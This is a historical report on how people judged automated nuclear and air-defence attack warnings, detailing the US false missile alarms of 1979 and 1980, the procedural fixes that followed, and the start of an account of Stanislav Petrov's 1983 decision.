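# Human judgment on automated attack warnings: nuclear false alarms and air-defence shootdowns, 1979 to the present

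## From sensor to decision: how attack warnings reach the people who must judge them

Armed forces use satellites, radars and computers to detect missile and aircraft attacks, and rely on people to judge, often within minutes, whether an apparent attack is real. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved a false satellite warning. In July 1988, the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, misread accurate radar data and shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655.

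Petrov worked in missile warning, where operators look for launches thousands of kilometres away on behalf of a head of state. The *Vincennes* crew worked in air defence, where a commander protects one ship, base or region and often has to decide on the spot. Most published detail about both kinds of work concerns American systems.

### From satellite to president

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

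Heat gives the first sign of a launch. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how satellites with infrared sensors detect a rocket within minutes of liftoff, while its motor still burns. The system compares the rocket's infrared signature with those from earlier missile launches. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that this is hard because other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar signatures. A sensor sensitive enough to catch every missile will also pick up some of those.

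Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, California and Massachusetts then track the missile itself through the middle of its flight. A satellite measures heat, while a radar measures radio waves bouncing off a solid object, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. American officials call this "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as the use of two independent sources that rest on different physical principles. It is a form of independent confirmation, which means evidence from a second source that would not share the first source's error. Two screens that draw on the same faulty computer do not provide independent confirmation, because the computer's error can appear on both.

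Confirming a warning takes time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, puts the warning time at about 15 minutes for the northern radars of the early 1960s and 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites that followed. On those figures, an officer who waits for radar to confirm an ICBM attack may wait until the missiles are halfway through their flight.

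In 1980 the results went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, did the main analysis. The other three were the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of a submarine attack, so their duty officers could compare two separate displays. Data from the remaining sensors reached those three posts only through NORAD.

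Hart and Goldwater describe three stages of consultation among these posts. A missile display conference linked the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

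The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. In the procedure that the Congressional Research Service describes, military leaders explain the attack and the options to the president over an emergency conference line. The president chooses from a book of prepared plans, which an aide carries in a case, and proves his identity with codes from a personal card. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described this system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

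### The decision window and launch on warning

The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a response could still be effective. Its length depends on the response. A president has only minutes to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, but can wait until after the first explosions to retaliate with submarines, which can survive an attack on American soil.

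A 1975 RAND Corporation study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 23 minutes for detection, the wait for radar, the conferences and the reading of codes. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would leave eight minutes for the entire chain.

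Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States wrote this option, and the related "launch under attack", into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Critics point out that American systems gave false warning of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. A president without the option would have to wait and would then have better information. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, argued that adding these options weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

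Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that no president would mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack. They add that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence. The last two claims are in tension, because a prompt option deters an enemy only if the enemy believes a president might act on what the sensors show.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

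A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A miss is a real attack that nobody recognises or acts on in time. Designers can reduce one by accepting more of the other, but American nuclear forces are required to avoid both. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order.

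*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 internal instruction, which US Strategic Command may since have replaced. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens anyone) and notification (telling the command centres). Operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports at each stage, but it "can never be eliminated".

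The adjustment differs with the stakes. For nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. Short-range missiles fired at troops abroad arrive much sooner, so commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. This is reasonable because soldiers lose little by sheltering from a false alarm. As a small safeguard against careless reports from these regional units, the instruction also requires an operator to perform two separate actions to release a missile warning. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which removes the check when operators are most tense.

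How far to believe a warning depends on its base rate, which is how often warnings of that kind turn out to be real. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 missile display conferences in 1979 over detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Officers held another 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

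Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a satellite system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year, and that the chance of a surprise attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, officers would face about a thousand false alarms and one real attack, so any single warning would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Now add a radar that, by coincidence, would also show missiles during one in every thousand of those false alarms. When satellite and radar agree, the chance of a real attack rises to about one in two. If the radar display shares the satellite's error, however, the chance stays at about one in a thousand. An attack is more likely during a political crisis or a battle, so the same warning is then more likely to be real.

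### From radar track to permission to fire

An air-defence engagement starts with a track, which is a combat system's record of a moving object, with a number, position, speed and altitude. Operators then have to work out what the object is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations* distinguishes three levels of this "combat identification". At the first level, operators classify the track as friend, foe or neutral; at the second, they establish the type of aircraft; and at the third, they try to determine intent. They can seldom do any of this from speed and altitude alone.

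Electronic identification is usually the quickest way to start. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code in one of several modes. Mode II is military. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, an account by the US Navy's historians, notes that Iranian military aircraft of the 1980s transmitted both. A Mode III reply therefore does not prove that an aircraft is civilian, and an enemy pilot might use it as a disguise. An aircraft that does not reply may be an attacker, or its transponder may be broken. Operators can also compare the track with flight schedules and air corridors, or send someone to look at the aircraft, if there is time.

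The next step is a radio challenge. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that American warships in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s called unknown aircraft on a military frequency and on the international distress frequency, which civil pilots are supposed to monitor. An official notice had told pilots to be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions, and warned that silence could put them at risk. But a ship's crew cannot tell from silence alone whether a pilot has not heard the call or is ignoring it.

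Operators classify the track using whatever evidence they have by then. One label that operators on those ships assigned was "unidentified assumed hostile", and an aircraft kept it until someone found reason to change it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had advertised Aegis, the radar and combat system on the Navy's newest cruisers, as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment".

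The last step is permission to fire. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may use their weapons, normally reserve this decision for an area commander, who can delegate it to a lower-level control centre. Under every set of rules, units also keep the right to defend themselves. After the frigate USS *Stark* was attacked in 1987, the US Navy made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

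Air-defence crews have less time to decide than people judging nuclear warnings. A jet at 350 knots covers almost six nautical miles a minute, so one that takes off 50 miles away is overhead in less than nine minutes. A captain who wants to fire before the jet can use its own missiles has even less time, during which the crew must send the IFF query, make the radio calls and classify the aircraft.

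### Default actions and the human in the loop

A default action is what happens under a procedure if nobody intervenes. At the top of the American nuclear chain, the default is not to launch, because every launch needs a president's order. Lower down, procedure may call for immediate action. In early June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command still had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of missile attack. In air defence, firing also requires an order, but once an aircraft is labelled "assumed hostile", it has to be shown not to be. If no new evidence arrives, it still looks like a threat as it gets closer.

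The same idea separates "human in the loop" from "human on the loop", two common phrases in writing on automated weapons. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, as some air-defence batteries do in automatic mode. American nuclear weapons policy since at least 2022 has been to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

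A person in the loop may still have very little to judge. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Under set conditions, including nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive, the design may have kept human safeguards to a minimum.

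### Four ways a person can change the outcome

Human intervention can go right or wrong in four ways, depending on whether the equipment was correct.

| What the equipment shows | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that is not happening | Rejects the warning | The false alarm goes no further |
| An attack that is not happening | Accepts the warning | A response to nothing, possibly against innocent people |
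| An attack that is happening | Rejects the warning | A miss |
| A harmless object, correctly recorded | Misreads it as an attacker | A false alarm of the person's own making |

Petrov's decision belongs in the first row, the only one of the four in which the person improves on the machine. People usually mean this case when they call human judgment a safeguard. If the person accepts a wrong warning, the outcome is the same as it would have been without a person, apart from the time the approval takes.

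An officer who dismissed a real attack warning would have the same few minutes and the same reasons for doubt as Petrov had when he dismissed a false one. Only the later arrival or absence of missiles would show whether the decision was right. No nuclear missile attack has tested these systems, so the record contains many warnings that officers rightly dismissed and none that they wrongly dismissed. It therefore can't show how often the same officers would have dismissed a real one. In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers they studied, who were good at recognising erroneous data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of such data.

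The downing of Iran Air 655 belongs in the fourth row. The radar recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew concluded that it was attacking. A more accurate sensor would not have corrected that error, because the ship's consoles already showed accurate figures.

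## False missile warnings in the United States, 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning equipment falsely indicated a missile attack on North America five times. The officers on duty disbelieved the data each time, and none of them telephoned President Carter. Much of the evidence comes from memoranda that his officials wrote within days of the warnings and that the government later declassified.

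Five alarms in eight months was unusual. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter of only seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. NORAD's commander gave every warning a formal confidence rating, which was "no" confidence in all seven cases.

NORAD was replacing its computers at the time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a new system with 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard type of military computer that was too small for the job, but the GAO blamed the false alarms on procedural errors and missing software checks.

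### From display conference to threat assessment

An alarm could lead first to a missile display conference of duty officers, then to a threat assessment conference with more senior people, and finally to a missile attack conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences of each type.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
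| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. They called one when a sensor detected a harmless physical event, or when someone moved or reset a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Conferences on possible threats rose from one every five days to one every two or three. A duty officer who had sat through dozens of these had good reason to expect no real threat at the next one either.

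NORAD spokesmen told the two senators that computers and communication lines, a separate source of error, sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. This figure was an estimate because NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980.

### A single radar track, 3 October 1979

Before dawn on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, falsely indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon's command centre brought William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, into a threat assessment conference. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that it was "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

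Under the rules, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have gone further and called a NUCFLASH conference, named for the code word for an accidental or unexplained missile launch or nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that the Soviet Union and the United States had signed an agreement on messages about such events in 1976. The conference would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

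The duty officer considered it but decided against it. Mount Hebo was one of three radars on the West Coast, and no second radar confirmed the track. The predicted time of impact was also passing.

This breach of procedure turned out well. A single missile appeared to be heading for open sea, so waiting a few minutes would do little harm and would show whether anything had landed. The choice would have looked much worse if a Soviet submarine had fired by accident, because the people who needed to talk to Moscow would have heard about it late. Odom doubted that the call would have helped. He wrote that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data on which nobody could have made a confident decision.

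NORAD's "high confidence" could also mean confidence that a radar was tracking a real object, not that an attack was under way. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a track with high confidence. The report was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

Investigators disagreed about what Mount Hebo had detected. Hart and Goldwater said it was a rocket body about to fall out of a low orbit, and GAO repeated this. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made falling debris seem less likely, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell debris from a missile. The senators wrote a year later and may have had the results of a longer inquiry, but they gave no reasons. The radar was an old type nicknamed "Fuzzy-7". In September 1980 the Air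 Force's inspector general, whom GAO quotes, classed it as a failure and could find no main cause for its poor performance.

### A simulated war on live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, the screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff had scheduled a test of new warning software, with a simulated third world war running on an off-line backup system. Part of the simulation reached the live displays, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern, unlike those of earlier false warnings, matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

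Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and had "inexplicably" moved to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that no one could reproduce the failure. In March 1980, General James Hartinger, who by then led NORAD, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

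Twelve days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an account that Brown had written for Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's operations staff could not tell at once that the attack was a simulation, and that they rightly began the procedures for a mass raid. Within 60 seconds, however, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) had noticed that the data were inconsistent. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected nothing and the infrared satellites had reported no launches, though both systems were working normally. NORAD's staff began to find the same contradictions after about a minute.

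The officers could do this because the simulation had entered the system downstream of the sensors. It appeared on every screen fed by NORAD's computer, but the data coming directly from satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

Even so, NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Brown conceded to Carter that this part of the response had gone wrong and ordered a review of the launch procedures for both kinds of aircraft. The State Department was less candid with allies. Its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a cable to the American mission at NATO, attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a political scientist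 at Stanford University, later pointed out that there had been no earlier alert.

Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Brown and the State Department both gave less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures probably measure different things, since officers on the conference line could have agreed that the data were false a little before NORAD issued its formal rating. A 2020 National Security Archive posting also gives eight minutes and puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400, but according to its headline, NORAD concluded at that point that an "Attack Was Underway". The headline almost certainly omits the word "no" by mistake. If NORAD had judged the attack real, the threat assessment would have become a missile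 attack conference at once, and nobody convened one.

Sources also conflict on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force, and the State Department told the allies much the same. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs as the warning arrived. That is compatible with Brown's account, because crews can strap in without an order to raise their alert level.

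Brown's version is the better supported. He had an interest in reassuring people, but he was writing to the president in a top-secret paper within two weeks of the event. He did not explain why SAC had not alerted bomber crews in November 1979, although by June 1980 its standing instructions were to do so on any indication of attack.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and objected that, according to reports, neither Carter nor the defense secretary had heard about it at the time. He also rejected a computer fault as an excuse, because people had made the decisions that followed. American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, was more sympathetic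 in private, writing that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Real missiles and an uncertain destination, 14 March 1980

Real missile launches prompted the next threat assessment conference. On the evening of 14 March 1980 in Washington (15 March in the Senate's list), a Soviet submarine force launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Shortly after a launch, a warning system can only estimate a fan-shaped area where the missile might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

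The conference lasted five minutes, until trackers could see that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened, and the emergency command aircraft began to roll as it did so. Odom thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference, but he considered it prudent. The launches were genuine, so an independent sensor would not have helped much in the first minutes. The officers had to wait to see more of the flight path.

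### Random 2s in the missile counts, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A device called a multiplexer assembled the messages after the main computer had analysed the sensor data. In May 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. A line check that should have read 000 could arrive as 002 or 200, and the receiving screen displayed it as a count of attacking missiles. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers saw nothing wrong, and they had no display that showed them what they were sending out.

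The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody had time to respond, and NORAD started a technical investigation. The fault recurred on 3 June and lasted about half an hour.

Brown sent Carter a detailed account on 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Hart and Goldwater add details, as does a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*. The clock times in these sources differ, but the intervals between events agree, so the table measures time from the first false display, which the senators put at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

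| Minutes | Events of 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles; 18 seconds later it shows more, and the count soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards the screen shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
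| About 26 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 to 32 | NORAD states that there is no attack; Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The duty officer ends the conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes, for three reasons, that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a missile. The numbers on the screens followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. The figures also differed considerably from post to post, although NORAD was supposed to be sending every post the same data.

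The first reason was the strongest. Brown noted that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. SAC had no direct line from the northern radars, so it could not check the 2,020 missiles against them by itself. But the satellites would have detected that many launches, and SAC's staff had already telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of any.

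The other two reasons depended on how this particular part had failed. If the fault had sent the same plausible number to every post, the officers would have had only the sensors to check the warning against. The November 1979 simulation had come much closer to that, showing a realistic attack on all the screens at once.

#### What happened automatically

SAC bomber crews started their engines before anyone had judged whether the warning was real. Brown explained to Carter that crews did this even when officers knew the data were ambiguous. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that SAC had kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard in the 1950s and 1960s, but now kept them all on the ground, where missiles from a nearby submarine could destroy them within minutes. He therefore thought SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, "however unlikely". Hart and Goldwater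 also defended the practice. Crews with their engines running still needed orders from senior civilian and military leaders before they could attack.

Crews of the command aircraft followed separate rules. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the crew of the emergency command post at Andrews automatically prepared for take-off and taxied into position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

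Nobody stopped the equivalent aircraft in the Pacific, which took off after NORAD had declared the alarm false and stayed up for several hours. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by telling everyone that there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedure was to send up its airborne command post whenever such a conference met. During the same conference, according to Budura, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. In a more confused situation, another officer might have taken that report for independent confirmation of an attack.

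#### The recurrence on 6 June

NORAD's engineers installed a software trap to catch the error if it came back. They also returned the live system to its 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap failed to stop the false data, SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and the bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines.

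This time the officers held a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO later listed the incident as a fifth threat assessment conference, but this appears to be a mistake. The White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that officers kept the incident below that level and that the emergency command aircraft did not move. Hart and Goldwater also counted only four threat assessment conferences. GAO's account contains at least one other error, since it attributes the March alarm to the Mount Hebo radar after correctly listing that radar under October two paragraphs earlier.

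### The date of Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. Brzezinski told Gates that Odom had called him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He expected everyone to be dead in half an hour, so he did not wake his wife. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

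In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this episode to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, and most of the evidence supports him. The Senate's timeline has the threat assessment conference on 3 June starting at about 2:50 a.m. The missile numbers in the account are much closer to the random 2s that appeared that night (200, 220 and 2,020) than to the 1,400 missiles of November. The Archive's 2020 posting also quotes Odom as saying on 3 June that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it "eerie".

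The June date would also explain why officials told reporters in November that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders. In 2012 the Archive suspected that the officials were hiding the call to Brzezinski, but if the call came in June, it had not yet happened when they spoke.

Gates's statement that military exercise tapes caused the alarm points the other way, because that was the popular explanation of the November alarm. But he published the story second-hand, sixteen years later, and could easily have attached the better-known cause to the wrong night.

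The story does not fit June perfectly either. The duty officers had decided that the data were false well before the conference opened, yet in Gates's account Brzezinski heard only the missile counts until the third call. Perhaps he remembered it as more dramatic than it was. If the account is roughly right, Brzezinski, who would advise the president, was not told of the officers' doubts in the first two calls, and he was ready to recommend retaliation based on counts they had already rejected. He did wait for confirmation before calling the president.

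### The procedural fixes of 1980

The first remedy after 3 June was to keep a secure telephone line open between the command centres at all times, so that staff could tell one another about a false display as soon as it appeared. The line was independent of the multiplexer, but it still depended on what NORAD's officers could see.

NORAD then moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and redesigned the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. Its programmers added checks that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. The command post got a display of what it was transmitting and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message was sent. These steps would have prevented the June incidents even with the faulty circuit. GAO reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages.

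SAC also changed its automatic response. Under the rule that Budura set out in July, SAC would now prepare its bombers only after NORAD had assigned medium or high confidence to a warning, or after direct sensor data showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater describe a looser version, in which the duty officer compared NORAD's figures with the direct data "under most conditions". Under either version, SAC accepted a slight delay in preparing its bombers in order to reduce unnecessary alerts. Weeks earlier, Brown had described the old practice to Carter as a necessary consequence of keeping the bombers on the ground.

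The remedy for the November alarm was more expensive. It was a separate $16 million computer centre in Colorado Springs, where staff could test software away from the live system. The centre began work in September 1980. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm but had been refused for lack of funds.

Engineers never fully confirmed the diagnosis of the June fault. Several laboratories examined the circuit and ruled out tarnish on its pins, and one contractor concluded that the chip was to blame. But on 12 July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

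### Did the human safeguards work?

After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The June 1980 incidents made him trust the computers less, and he told Carter that the situation was "very serious", but he still trusted the staff. On 13 June he wrote that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June. They wrote that the "human part" of the system had evaluated the false data correctly.

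The record supports Brown's account of what happened, but it cannot support "no chance". Officers who wrongly accepted one false alarm in ten would still have a better-than-even chance of judging five in a row correctly. Three of the five also came from the same faulty device and produced the same contradictions on the screens, so they were hardly separate tests of judgment.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises, Sagan made a broader case against Brown's confidence, arguing that the same errors could have been far more dangerous in other circumstances. If a false display had coincided with Soviet missile tests or occurred during a political crisis, anxious officers might have sent the bombers into the air, or worse. The alarm of 14 March shows that such a coincidence was possible, because real Soviet missiles were in flight that evening and the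 area they might hit included part of Oregon. If the multiplexer had failed during those five minutes, the officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the warning, which was that the sensors showed nothing.

The evidence on political tension is weaker. Relations were worse in June 1980 than in November 1979 because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and the officers handled the June alarms at least as calmly. But American and Soviet forces were not confronting each other on either occasion, so these alarms do not show how the same people would have behaved during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

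Sagan also thought that defence officials were slow to learn. By blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, they could avoid asking why the command system let such small faults spread so far. GAO's findings on the message format and the missing checks support his view, as does the refusal to pay for a test computer until after the accident it might have prevented. However, officials did learn something between the two alarms. In June, no fighters took off, and the emergency command aircraft at Andrews stayed on the ground.

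Blair objects to launch-under-attack plans because even a correct judgment is worth less if leaders have little time to use it. Once the older need for confirmation had weakened, decisions depended much more on how officers read the sensors. Critics of keeping land-based missiles on high alert argue on the same grounds that a false warning is more dangerous when the missiles are ready to fire almost at once. According to Blair, warning failures continued after 1980, though they did not lead to further alerts.

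Journalists raised another risk that Brown's memoranda to Carter did not address. Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, which could look to the Americans like preparation for an attack. A Pentagon official they asked would not rule out such a chain reaction. He said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

Inside the White House, Odom's conclusion was closer to Blair's than to Brown's. His June 1980 memorandum, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Odom also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". According to the *Preface* by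 the State Department's Office of the Historian, the false alarms intensified existing concern about the command system. Carter signed new directives on continuity of government and nuclear targeting within two months.

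## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed within minutes by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. When he died in 2017, headlines called him "the man who saved the world", according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019).

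Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, credits Petrov with a correct judgment but concludes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Several command posts ranked above Petrov's, and Soviet forces did not plan to fire on a warning alone.

There is much less evidence about this alarm than about the American ones. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and had to work from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The Soviet Union kept the alarm secret, and General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded its missile-defence and early-warning forces, made it public in the early 1990s. Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave 15 to 30 years after the alarm.

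### The night at Serpukhov-15

Serpukhov-15 was a military settlement south-west of Moscow. Its control centre received data from Oko ("eye"), a network of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The Soviet military had accepted Oko into service in December 1982, although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters. Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms. He spent most of his time improving the software and regularly worked twelve-hour shifts as duty officer to stay familiar with the system. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he was filling in for a sick colleague that night.

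A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled sitting still for a few seconds, staring at the panel. The siren went off again for a second, third, fourth and fifth launch, and the message changed to "missile strike". Nearly all accounts give five launches in total, but the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* has five after the first, which would make six.

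Operators in the hall below jumped up and looked towards Petrov's command post. According to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he shouted into an intercom for them to get back to work. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors themselves and saw no missile. Petrov telephoned the headquarters of the early-warning army and reported a false alarm.

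Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview by the journalist David Hoffman. Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, quotes Votintsev, who remembered the report coming even sooner, "literally within a minute". Petrov then had to wait, and he told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened.

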